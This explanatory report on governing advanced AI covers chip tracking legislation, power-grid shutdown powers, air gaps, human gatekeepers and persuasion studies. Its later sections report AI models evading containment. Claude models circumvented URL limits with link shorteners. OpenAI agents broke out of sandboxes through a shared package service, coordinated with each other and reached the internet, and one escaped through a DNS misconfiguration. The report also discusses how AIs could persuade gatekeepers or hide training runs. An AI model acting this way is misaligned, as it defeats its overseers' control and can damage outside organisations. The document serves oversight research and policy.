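American lawmakers have concentrated on the location of chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on 26 March 2026. A June 2026 text published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

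Checks on chips need not be built into the chips themselves. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version of the bill, which lists periodic on-site audits as one of about four options and lets the Commerce Department choose among them. Rehman, who admits to having no legal experience, makes two sensible complaints. The first is that owners who can foresee an inspection have time to hide things, which is why nuclear inspectors come at short notice. The second is that a year is a long time given the pace of AI.

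The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the technology works. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately they could track the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account, and adds that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation. Less than three weeks later Nvidia announced its own tracking requirement, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

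The bill was not yet law in early December 2026, but Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last congressional leader whose consent it needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Two related measures were to go with it. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment.

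None of this would let a government stop a chip remotely. According to *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund advocating for the bill, the bill must not be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofence (a function that disables a chip outside a permitted area). Under the Act, the authorities would learn that a chip had gone missing, and prosecutors and export officials would decide how to respond.

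### Objections to hardware control

A mechanism built into new chips doesn't cover the chips people already own. The Foundation for American Innovation thinks an update to the chips' internal software could make Nvidia chips traceable after they have been exported. Fleet Intelligence does work on the older Hopper generation, though without the attestation. Existing chips should also shrink as a share of the total. Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts from 2025 that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, which would leave the 2025 stock at only a hundredth of the total by the end of the decade. This is reassuring if the aim is to govern the largest models of the day, but much less so if the aim is to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger, because 100,000 old chips will still do $10^{26}$ operations in 29 days.

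Smuggling weakens the claim that chips are excludable. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of over $100 million each. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that $1 billion of Nvidia's AI chips had entered China within three months, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*. At $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips, enough to finish the example run in 87 days if they were all gathered in one place.

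Defenders of compute governance can reply that smuggling is expensive and slow, and that a rival who gets some chips late is still behind one who gets all of them on time. The US Senate has also passed a bill that would pay informants between 10% and 30% of the fines resulting from their information. These are fair points about a race between countries, but they matter less if a single dangerous system anywhere is enough to cause a catastrophe.

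Thresholds that count operations become less effective as algorithms improve. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year, then after three years 12,500 chips could do in 29 days what once took 100,000 chips the same time. Regulators could lower the threshold to match, but it would then cover more and more ordinary users. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge this problem and conclude that a lasting halt may also have to restrict research on algorithms, perhaps by banning certain lines of work and monitoring researchers. Regulators would then have to police information again, which loses much of the advantage of controlling chips.

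A developer could also spread a training run over many sites so that no site stands out. Ten sites of 10,000 chips each would still be conspicuous, but a thousand sites of 100 chips each would not. Those smaller sites would have to exchange results over ordinary long-distance connections, so the run would need methods that tolerate long waits between exchanges. Progress on such methods would undermine limits on linking chips and rules based only on building size. It wouldn't affect a registry that counts chips by owner or a licence that meters each chip separately.

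The owner has physical possession of the chip, often for years, and may have reasons to cheat. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, mentions concealing smuggling, avoiding remote shutdown by a regulator and evading taxes. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access may be able to extract the chip's secret key. A cheap computer in Malaysia could then sign the replies while the real chip ran elsewhere, and the replies would still pass the timing check. Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by its physical characteristics, which are harder to copy than a key. Their proof of concept recognised chips again with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. Monitoring by software alone is probably weaker still. These defences don't have to be perfect if inspectors also visit and count the chips,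 and Barnett and colleagues rate periodic inspections as ready to use now.

Copied weights are the hardest case. Once a developer publishes a model, or a thief takes it, anyone with a suitable server can run it, and controls on large clusters cannot recover it. Most of the available measures must be taken before the weights are copied: securing them better, limiting open release, or not training the model at all. Afterwards, the authorities would have to control small hardware. One idea is to make a model run only on particular chips, so that a leaked file would be useless without them. Barnett and colleagues give both this idea and the monitoring of consumer computers their lowest readiness rating.

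Finally, a central control is itself a target. In 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a statement against backdoors and kill switches, writing that there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor. The engineering concern is sound, though Nvidia also had a commercial motive, since Beijing had summoned it over its H20 chips. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes the Chinese regulator's claim that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Anyone who stole the signing key for a licence scheme could let every smuggled chip run indefinitely, and anyone who blocked the renewals could stop the chips used by hospitals, banks and AI laboratories. The thief might be a hostile state or a capable AI system. A government with the key could also use it against rivals or critics.

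Designers can reduce these risks by publishing the code and dividing the key among several holders. They can also build mechanisms that only report, as Nvidia has done with Fleet Intelligence. Such a tool is much safer, but it cannot stop anything by itself.

### What a halt or a cap would demand

Barnett and colleagues list the technical measures that governments would need to halt dangerous AI work worldwide, and compare five plans for doing so. Every plan requires substantial control over compute, through chip tracking, data centre monitoring or manufacturing restrictions. Most also require tight security for model weights and limits on open release.

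In one of the plans, "Last-minute Wake-up", governments act only after serious harm has occurred. They would deal with the emergency, perhaps with crude measures such as cutting the power to a site, and then set up worldwide monitoring in which chips either shut down completely or run only workloads that inspectors can verify. Barnett and colleagues hope to leave consumer computers alone unless advanced models have already spread or dangerous work needs very little computation by then.

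Another plan, the "Chip Production Moratorium", would stop the manufacture of new AI chips. Instead of working out what a chip is doing, each country would only have to check that its rivals' factories are idle, which satellite images and electricity monitoring can help with. Barnett and colleagues think the moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades, possibly without any control over existing chips, but only if the hardware needed for dangerous AI doesn't exist yet. With computing power growing tenfold in two years, that condition becomes less likely to hold each year the moratorium is put off.

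*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes standing limits on AI instead of an emergency halt. People might eventually choose to exceed the limits, but only once they have the scientific understanding and governance to do so safely. Aguirre wants to prevent systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, but allow powerful tools that don't combine all three. Developers would have to measure and report all the computation used to train and run a model. Hard caps on computation for both training and running would be enforced by law and by security features in the chips, like those in modern phones. He also proposes strict liability for the most dangerous systems and tiered safety requirements.

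Aguirre calls caps on computation practical and says the main thing missing is political will. Barnett and colleagues are less optimistic about the engineering, and give low readiness ratings to several of the mechanisms that such caps would use. The products available in late 2026 support their view for now, since Nvidia offers tools that locate and identify a chip but not the tamper-proof meter that a cap needs.

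A cap on training also has to count all the computation that went into the model, or a developer could split one large run into several stages that each stay below the limit. Aguirre wants the cap on operation to keep AI from running too fast as well as from becoming too powerful. A meter could enforce that cap on a data centre running 12,500 copies of a model, but one copy on one server does no more arithmetic than the server's ordinary work, so a hardware limit low enough to stop that copy would stop the ordinary work too.

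## Control through the electricity supply

Cutting the power with an ordinary circuit breaker stops any AI chip, including a smuggled one, no matter who made or owns it. Grid operators already have legal powers to cut off large users of electricity. But these powers exist to prevent blackouts, and a data centre can often comply by switching to its own generators and continuing to compute.

### From the power station to the server

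A large site usually draws on a grid fed by many power stations, so shutting down one station won't stop the site. Section 202(c) of the US Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary take control of generating plants in an emergency, but the purpose is to meet demand, not to cut supply. Mint's *Trump administration taps data centres for backup power ahead of snowstorm* describes how the Energy Department used its emergency powers in January 2026 to make data centres' backup generators available to the grid.

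Power can also be cut at the grid connection. The grid operator, which keeps supply and demand in balance, can tell the local utility to disconnect a customer. The utility then opens the breakers at the substation, where transformers lower the voltage for the site. The breakers open in a fraction of a second, but the order may take minutes to arrive in a sudden shortage, or come with a day's notice if the reduction is planned. The order also needs a legal basis, such as the Texas law described below.

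The utility has no control beyond the substation. If it cuts the power, batteries take over at once and typically carry the load for a few minutes while diesel generators start. Many data centres have tens of these generators, according to Mint, and they run for as long as there is fuel. Staff can shut everything down within minutes, often with switches meant for fires and electrical accidents, and the owner needs nobody's permission. If the owner refused, a government would need a court order or an emergency power, and people at the site to carry out the shutdown.

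A technician at the server can cut the power to one machine in seconds and leave its neighbours running. This is the most precise place to cut the supply, but the technician has to know which machine to pick.

### Powers to cut off a data centre

In June 2025, Texas passed Senate Bill 6, one of the most explicit laws on this kind of control. COMPASS's *Senate Bill 6* (2025), a guide from the University of Texas, explains that the law applies mainly to new users of 75 megawatts (MW) or more. When a grid emergency reaches a set point, ERCOT, the grid operator for most of the state, can have utilities order these users to start their backup generators or reduce their load. Before doing so, ERCOT must give notice and use nearly all its other reserves.

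The law also covers "firm load shed", in which an operator prevents a possible grid collapse by cutting off customers who normally have an uninterrupted supply. Utilities must have a procedure for cutting off customers connected directly to the high-voltage transmission network, and must install the necessary equipment before connecting them. These requirements apply only to large users that connect after 31 December 2025, and exempt certain critical industrial and natural gas facilities. A separate voluntary programme pays large users to reduce demand with at least 24 hours' notice.

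The order's weakness for AI safety is that a site can start generators instead of reducing load. A site with enough diesel can comply without stopping any servers. The law defines backup generation as equipment that can serve at least half of a site's demand, so even a site with the minimum could keep half its servers running.

Recent federal orders also leave data centres running, because they move them to backup power to free up electricity for other users. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, reports that in October the Energy Department authorised PJM, the country's largest grid operator, to direct large users to backup power if necessary. Kenney (2026), in *Heatwaves Push US To Use Emergency Energy Backups*, describes a similar order from the summer, which exempted first responders, air traffic control and water treatment. An official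 who wanted to stop a rogue agent would also need a different legal basis, because there would be no electricity shortage to cite.

### The 2026 pause in Texas

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, and the state's electricity regulator to connect no more data centres until they had audited the projects waiting to join the grid. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) quotes his reasons, which include keeping energy affordable, the grid reliable and water available to local communities. The audit covers each project's finances, ownership, power, water and effects on its neighbours, but not what its computers will do. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the pause applied equally to data centres for AI, cryptocurrency and cloud storage.

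The Texas freeze on data-center permits didn't disconnect anyone. By September, Oracle had delivered six of eight buildings at the Stargate campus in Abilene, which serves OpenAI, and the last two probably came online around 1 November (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*).

In September, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. The state resumed reviewing those in mid-November, although La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* dates ERCOT's full report to 10 December. Abbott had lost his bid for re-election by then. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that his successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium until lawmakers can pass stricter rules. A governor can evidently halt new connections with a letter, but a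 pause that depends on electricity prices and elections may end for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

### What one disconnection would stop

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2, could supply 946 MW to its computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) had moved it to second place by November, behind a site in New Carlisle with 1,037 MW. If a server with eight chips draws about 10 kilowatts (kW), Colossus 2 can power

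$$\frac{946{,}000 \text{ kW}}{10 \text{ kW}} = 94{,}600 \text{ servers},$$

or about 757,000 chips. With one copy of a trillion-weight model on each server, a single disconnection would stop some 95,000 copies, provided that somebody also shut down the backup power. Epoch AI says its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which gives a range of roughly 68,000 to 132,000 servers.

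A single copy running elsewhere would draw 10 kW, too little for any grid operator to notice. Eight American homes draw about as much, at an average of 1.2 kW each.

Sites between these extremes can also matter. Suppose a data centre draws just under 75 MW, the usual threshold in the Texas law, and that cooling adds 20% to the power its computers need. It could then run 6,250 servers, or 50,000 chips. At the speed assumed in the earlier training example, those chips would complete $10^{26}$ operations in 58 days. A developer could therefore train a very large model at a site too small for ERCOT to order onto backup power under the 75 MW rule. (The regulator can lower the threshold, but so far its purpose in doing so would be to protect the grid.)

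### Power draw as evidence

Electricity can also show inspectors where large amounts of computing might be taking place. The energy a site has used puts a ceiling on the computation it has done. In the running example, a server performs $3.2 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second on 10 kW, or $3.2 \times 10^{11}$ operations per joule, so a training run of $10^{26}$ operations needs

$$\frac{10^{26}}{3.2 \times 10^{11}} \approx 3.1 \times 10^{14} \text{ joules} \approx 87 \text{ gigawatt-hours}.$$

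A site can't have completed a training run if it has used less electricity than its chips would need for that run. An inspector has to know which chips the site contains, because more efficient ones would need less electricity.

High consumption proves much less. Colossus 2 could complete an 87-gigawatt-hour training run in under four days, or spread it over a month using 13% of its capacity while the rest served customers. In the second case, its total draw might look the same as if it had spent the whole month answering questions. Epoch AI warns that a site can run many jobs at once and that Epoch's figures show capacity, not actual draw.

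A utility's meter measures the power a data center actually draws, but outsiders have to estimate capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI sometimes infers it from visible cooling equipment. When it can find out how many chips a site has, it gets a better estimate by multiplying that number by the server power needed per chip. Its *AI Data Centers* (2026) covers 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia. *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that the tracked sites held only about 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026, though few of the missing sites are likely to be larger than those already found.

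Requests for grid connections don't reliably predict what will be built. ERCOT's queue of requests totals 474 gigawatts, about as much as 500 sites like Colossus 2 and more than five times the Texas grid's record demand. Kern quotes the state's chief electricity regulator as saying that much of this load "will not actually come here".

Second-to-second changes in power draw may help show whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers. Chips that train a model together tend to alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their consumption can rise and fall in step, whereas customer demand is more likely to follow the time of day. Barnett and colleagues list classifying workloads from external measurements as an option for monitoring data centres. However, an operator trying to hide a training run could smooth the pattern with batteries or meaningless calculations,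 and a company might also smooth it for ordinary reasons.

Power readings cannot show what a model is trying to do. A dangerous agent running on one server in Colossus 2 would use about 0.001% of the site's power capacity, and planning an attack may take no more electricity than a harmless task such as planning a holiday.

### Limits on cutting the power

The threat of a power cut gives site owners a reason to generate their own electricity, and a site with its own power station may not need the grid at all. Kern finds that the Texas projects going ahead tend to have their own power, including a plant that Chevron is building to supply Microsoft without a grid connection. Rules on grid connections also encourage this. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), a legal note written the day after Abbott's letter, suggests that developers in a hurry consider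 ways to start operating without going through ERCOT. The law firm McGuireWoods had already advised taking the risk of disconnection into account when planning backup generation.

Governments still have some control over these sites. If a new data centre connects directly to a power station that already serves the Texas grid, the regulator can require the data centre to reduce its load in emergencies. COMPASS notes that the arrangement is approved automatically if the regulator doesn't decide within 60 days. A wholly private plant is not subject to that review, but if it burns gas, it still needs an air permit and usually a pipeline, which someone can close.

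Geography also limits control through the electricity supply. Even within Texas, about 50 counties lie outside ERCOT's authority, and disconnecting a model that runs on several continents would take orders from several governments at nearly the same time. If one government delayed, the model might have time to copy itself elsewhere.

Cutting the power could also harm people who have nothing to do with AI. A very large data centre often has its own substation, so the utility can disconnect it without blacking out a nearby hospital, but a small server room may share a line with that hospital. Even at a large site, the hospital's records or diagnostic software might run on the same servers as the dangerous system. Suddenly removing a gigawatt of demand can also disrupt the grid, so under the Texas law utilities are expected to coordinate disconnection with the customer to reduce demand more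 smoothly.

Shutting down a data center over a false alarm costs more as people come to depend on AI services. If each chip in Colossus 2 rented for $2 an hour, a one-day shutdown would lose about $36 million in rent. A government could afford that to avert a catastrophe. But hospitals, banks and other customers could lose far more, and officials who feared those losses might wait too long for conclusive evidence.

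### Whether energy adds anything to control of chips

Most proposals for governing AI through physical infrastructure concentrate on chips. The argument for paying more attention to electricity is that controlling the supply can work with today's hardware. A breaker needs no new chip design or secret signing key, so it can still work when a chip's own controls have failed. Controlling the power also makes escape harder for an AI system that depends on a particular site, because besides getting past software, it would have to secure generators, fuel and perhaps the cooperation of staff.

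Grid connections also give governments a chance to ask questions before a site opens. La Nación reports that ERCOT had received replies from 93% of 465 projects by 5 November, three months after Abbott's letter. Governments could use the same process to ask who will use the computers and whether they will train frontier models. Cryptocurrency offers precedents for treating one kind of computing differently. Hydro-Québec has a special tariff for blockchain computing that lets it require customers to reduce their demand, and Kazakhstan cut off cryptocurrency miners during a power shortage in 2022.

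The argument against relying on electricity is that chips are a better point of control for almost every purpose. Electricity is harder to restrict because almost any country can generate it, from many different fuels. Chip controls could in principle distinguish one computing job from another, while cutting the power stops them all. A regulator also has to know where the chips are before it can decide which building to disconnect. Both methods are weakest against copies of an AI system running on small-scale hardware. Barnett and colleagues think it would be relatively straightforward to shut down AI systems confined to data centres, but are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that had spread widely across personal computers.

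This argument is convincing for deciding who may train a frontier model, where electricity adds little beyond evidence about the size of a site. It is less convincing for stopping a known site immediately, because the chip-level controls that might do this more precisely mostly don't exist yet. Existing electricity law doesn't provide an emergency stop either. A law that did would have to cover the site's batteries and generators and require the site to stop computing, not just stop drawing from the grid. It would also need to say who can order a shutdown and on what evidence. Hospitals and other essential users would need somewhere else to run their software before anyone gave such an order.

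## Control of networks, machines and people as channels of action

Operators can leave an AI system running and still restrict its *channels of action*, the routes by which its output changes the world. This can be much more selective than cutting the power. A company could stop an agent from spending money without interrupting the hospital software on the same servers. But no single organisation controls all of the many channels.

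| Channel | Main control | Who operates it |
|---|---|---|
| Network links | Disconnection, or a link that carries data one way only | AI developer or data centre owner |
| Software permissions | Rules on which files, tools and accounts an agent may use | Developer, or the customer who runs the agent |
| Robots and industrial machines | Physical interlocks | Owner of the machine |
| Automated laboratories and made-to-order DNA | Screening of orders and customers | Laboratories and DNA suppliers |
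| Payments | Spending limits and identity checks | Banks, payment firms and account holders |
| People | Approval rules, and limits on who talks to the system | The people's employer |

### How complete the controls are

Disconnection is the most thorough of these controls, but a useful system needs some data to go in or come out. A *data diode* allows traffic in only one direction. It is typically an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, so no signal can travel back through it whatever the software does. A power plant can use one to send out readings without letting commands in. An AI laboratory might want the reverse, so that staff could load web pages and software into an isolated cluster without letting anything out. Staff would then need another route to get the results out.

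A weaker measure is to limit how fast data can leave. The one-terabyte weight file from the earlier example contains $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits. Over an outgoing link capped at a million bits a second, copying it would take

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{10^{6}} = 8 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 93 days, which gives staff time to notice. But an attack on another company's server may need only a few thousand characters of code, and those would leave in a fraction of a second.

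Many agents need a network link to do their work, so their operators rely on software permissions, which are easy to set too loosely. An agent that is only permitted to read web pages can still send a message or a command by putting it in a long web address and requesting that page. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, limits the length of the addresses that some of its tools accept to prevent this. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that several Claude models got around the limit with free link-shortening services.

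Industrial machines have some of the oldest controls. An *interlock* physically prevents a dangerous action under certain conditions, such as a switch that cuts the power to a robot arm when someone opens the gate of its cage. If engineers wire it directly into the power supply, no computer can override it. Interlocks are common in factories, but they mostly protect against accidents rather than deliberate harm by the machine's controller. Some plants also run their safety systems on computers, which can be hacked. In 2017, attackers got malicious software, later named Triton, into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Drones and household robots don't operate in cages, so a gate switch can't protect people from them.

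An automated laboratory carries out experiments that customers specify in software, and DNA suppliers make sequences to order. Both can be controlled by checking orders before filling them. A DNA supplier can compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily, but others don't, and a laboratory can also buy a machine that makes DNA on the premises. Automated laboratories are newer and have no equally established practice for checking what customers request.

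Banks generally have to identify their customers and can freeze accounts, and an operator can give an agent a card with a low spending limit. Cryptocurrency is harder to control because any person or program with the secret key to a wallet can spend from it.

Gaps in these controls matter less when a harmful plan needs several channels in sequence. To obtain a dangerous piece of DNA, a system would need a network link, a way to pay, a supplier who accepts the order and someone to receive the parcel, and blocking any one of these would stop the plan. Gaps matter more when one channel can replace another. A system without a robot, for example, can pay or persuade a person to do the work. Developers therefore have most to gain from controls on the network, through which a system reaches most other channels, and on people, who can stand in for most of them.

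### Training without the internet

Developers want agents that can use the web, so they have given models access to real websites during training and testing. They began to withdraw this access in 2026, after models being tested broke into outside organisations' systems.

On 9 October, Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. It had previously done so only for some high-risk and cybersecurity tests. It dropped some public tests and moved others offline. According to Search Engine Journal, the cutoff will last until Anthropic confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch the behaviour that prompted it, such as submitting real forms on government websites. Anthropic announced no change to web access in the products it sells.

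Anthropic has also introduced tools to detect and block such behaviour, and they stopped every reported case when the company tried them. This is a fairly weak test, because the engineers presumably knew what those cases looked like. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports Anthropic's view that alignment training alone may not prevent unintended actions, so developers also need restricted access and continuous monitoring.

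OpenAI made a broader change. On 23 October, it said it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's statement, which describes an "offline world" made from saved and indexed web pages. An agent there still has a browser and coding tools, but its requests go to those pages, so any form it fills in doesn't reach a real website. OpenAI also lets agents exchange messages only with other agents that it has approved.

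The offline world is not a strict air gap. OpenAI was already using it on 20 September, when a model got out through an error in the settings of the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses. The error could let the model out only because some connection to the outside still existed.

OpenAI then paused frontier training and set teams of its own agents to look for weaknesses. They found unknown software flaws and ways to break out of virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to keep programs apart. They did not find a route to the internet that they could easily use without the monitors detecting them. OpenAI fixed flaws that the agents had found and resumed training on 1 October. The search is good evidence that the defences improved, but it covers only what OpenAI's current agents could find. Even a machine with no network connection can sometimes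 leak information, for example through the radio signals mentioned earlier.

OpenAI says that training and most testing do not require the internet. Infocom, a Greek technology news site, points out that it is still uncertain whether models learn as well from saved pages and simulations. Real websites change, fail and respond to what a visitor does, and saved pages may reproduce little of this.

Offline training also protects the outside world only until release. OpenAI builds many of its models to power agents such as Dots, which browse the web and run applications for customers. An agent with little experience of real websites may then get most of it while working for customers. Outside testers are another gap because they run their own test environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces three break-ins to a wrong setting at one such tester. In a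 separate case, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

### The October letter and the cost of an air gap

In mid-October 2026, a group of scientists published an open letter asking for disconnection by default. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the methods behind modern AI. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reported more than 200 signatures, and Infocom later counted 499. *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026) quotes David Lie of the University of Toronto as saying that fears about models breaking out during tests directly prompted the letter.

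*AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports a request that organisations "initially default to air gapping" when they develop, deploy or test "cyber-capable" models, meaning those that can find and exploit flaws in software. The signatories see this as a starting point, and want an international body to set standards for connecting such models more safely and to keep a register of containment failures that would eventually become public. For models that stay connected, they think operators should take into account how poorly anyone can predict the models' behaviour when setting permissions.

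The letter has no legal force. No US federal law specifically governs these models, as NDTV notes, so American developers can largely decide for themselves whether to disconnect them. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, responded that the EU's AI Act is already sufficient. The AI researcher Yann LeCun did not sign. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists* reports his view that the incidents came from engineering failures and are not a sign of existential risk. He may be right, but that is hardly an argument against the letter's main request, because the signatories also blame poor security practice and better isolation is an obvious remedy for an engineering failure.

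The practical burden is a more serious objection. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect require research teams to work inside them, in places such as Iowa. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026) reports that he doubts the security benefit would justify such a large burden on a company that did this alone.

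An anonymous OpenAI security engineer has said the burden would be large because thousands of researchers constantly build, change and test the environments in which models train, and the training runs need many kinds of tools and resources. Behind an air gap, staff would have to carry in each new piece of software or data, and preferably check it first. OpenAI reported in August that tighter security, even without a full air gap, had brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research.

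Adler's objection is much weaker against the offline world, which restricts the model's access and apparently lets researchers keep working remotely. The objection also depends partly on a company acting alone. A rule that applied to every developer would remove the competitive disadvantage, though research would still be slower for all of them. One compromise would be to air-gap only the riskiest work, such as tests of a model's hacking ability with its safeguards switched off, which would require far fewer people on site. But an air gap would end the service for a model that customers use over the internet.

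### People who act on what the system says

Someone has to read a contained system's output. That person may have passwords, a bank account and keys to the building, and no hardware can stop them from acting on what they read. Moving the researchers inside the data centre doesn't close this channel either.

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky began testing how reliable a human gatekeeper would be, using role-played games known as the AI-box experiments. He played an AI confined to a computer, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, who could let it out. They talked by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper had to keep talking but could refuse release for any reason or none, and Yudkowsky could not offer real money or favours. The first two volunteers had been confident that no AI could persuade them, but both let him out. By his own account, he later played three more games for larger sums, won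 the first, lost the other two and then stopped.

These games are weak evidence. The players agreed to keep the conversations private, so nobody else can examine what changed the gatekeepers' minds or judge whether it would work on a trained operator. Five games are also too few to estimate a success rate. Even if the chance of success was the same each time, three wins in five are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The gatekeepers also knew that releasing a pretend AI would harm nobody. At most, the games suggest that people who feel certain they would refuse can be wrong.

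There is now much better evidence on persuasion in general, though not on persuading gatekeepers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations, and published their analysis plans in advance. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a human persuader, usually for about 14 minutes and without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

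The table gives each human group's effect relative to the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved people than that group did. The first four leads come from a combined analysis of the three experiments, and the last from the second experiment alone. In the first experiment alone, the AI's lead over the elite debaters was 6.0 points.

| Human persuaders | Effect of humans (points) | AI's lead (points) |
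|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research time. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned and spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. No one in these first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

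The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from the amount of information it could supply. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, and the number of factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

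Keepers can therefore make a system less persuasive by limiting the length and speed of its messages, without restricting it as much as the short-answer systems described earlier. But in the experiment, these limits only reduced the AI's persuasiveness to that of coached debating champions, who still moved people by nearly ten points.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence.

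Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This is fairly reassuring for politics but much less so for containment, because a gatekeeper who changes their mind a week later may already have opened the connection.

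These results don't show how often an AI could persuade people to release it from containment. The participants had no duty to resist, little to lose and no warning that their partner might try to manipulate them. A trained gatekeeper knows that the other party is an AI and can consult colleagues. But the AI had only a few minutes with each person, whereas a system in a laboratory may work with the same staff for months.

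The number of people with access also matters. Suppose that each of 100 employees has a 1% chance of being talked into opening a channel, and that any one of them can do it alone. The chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

If two particular employees must both approve, and they decide independently, the chance falls to $0.01^2$, or 1 in 10,000. If any two of the hundred can approve, it is still about 26%. An employer should therefore name the approvers in advance. It should also keep at least one of them from talking to the system, since the same argument could otherwise persuade both. That approver should not have to rely on the other's account of the request.

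Human approval is also slow. An agent may take thousands of actions in a day, and a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each one needs more than eight hours to check 1,000. Someone under that pressure is likely to start approving requests without reading them properly. Operators can avoid this by requiring approval only for a few kinds of action, such as payments or changes to network access, but then software permissions have to block harmful actions of every other kind.

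## The record of containment in tests and incidents

In 2026, capable AI agents repeatedly acted on outside computer systems that their developers had not intended them to touch. Nearly all the known cases began in a developer's own tests or training runs, on computers that the developer or a contractor controlled. These cases are the best evidence so far of how containment works in practice, although most of the evidence comes from the companies involved.

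### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet access. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its products from helping with cyberattacks. The agents also ran without the automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI's products use.

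The sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report of August, agents used this service to leave each other messages and to reach the internet.

The breakout attempts began in May, during training on ordinary tasks. On 8 May an agent couldn't reach the files it needed to fill in a spreadsheet, so it tried to break out and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this unauthorised access around then. On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the package service. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

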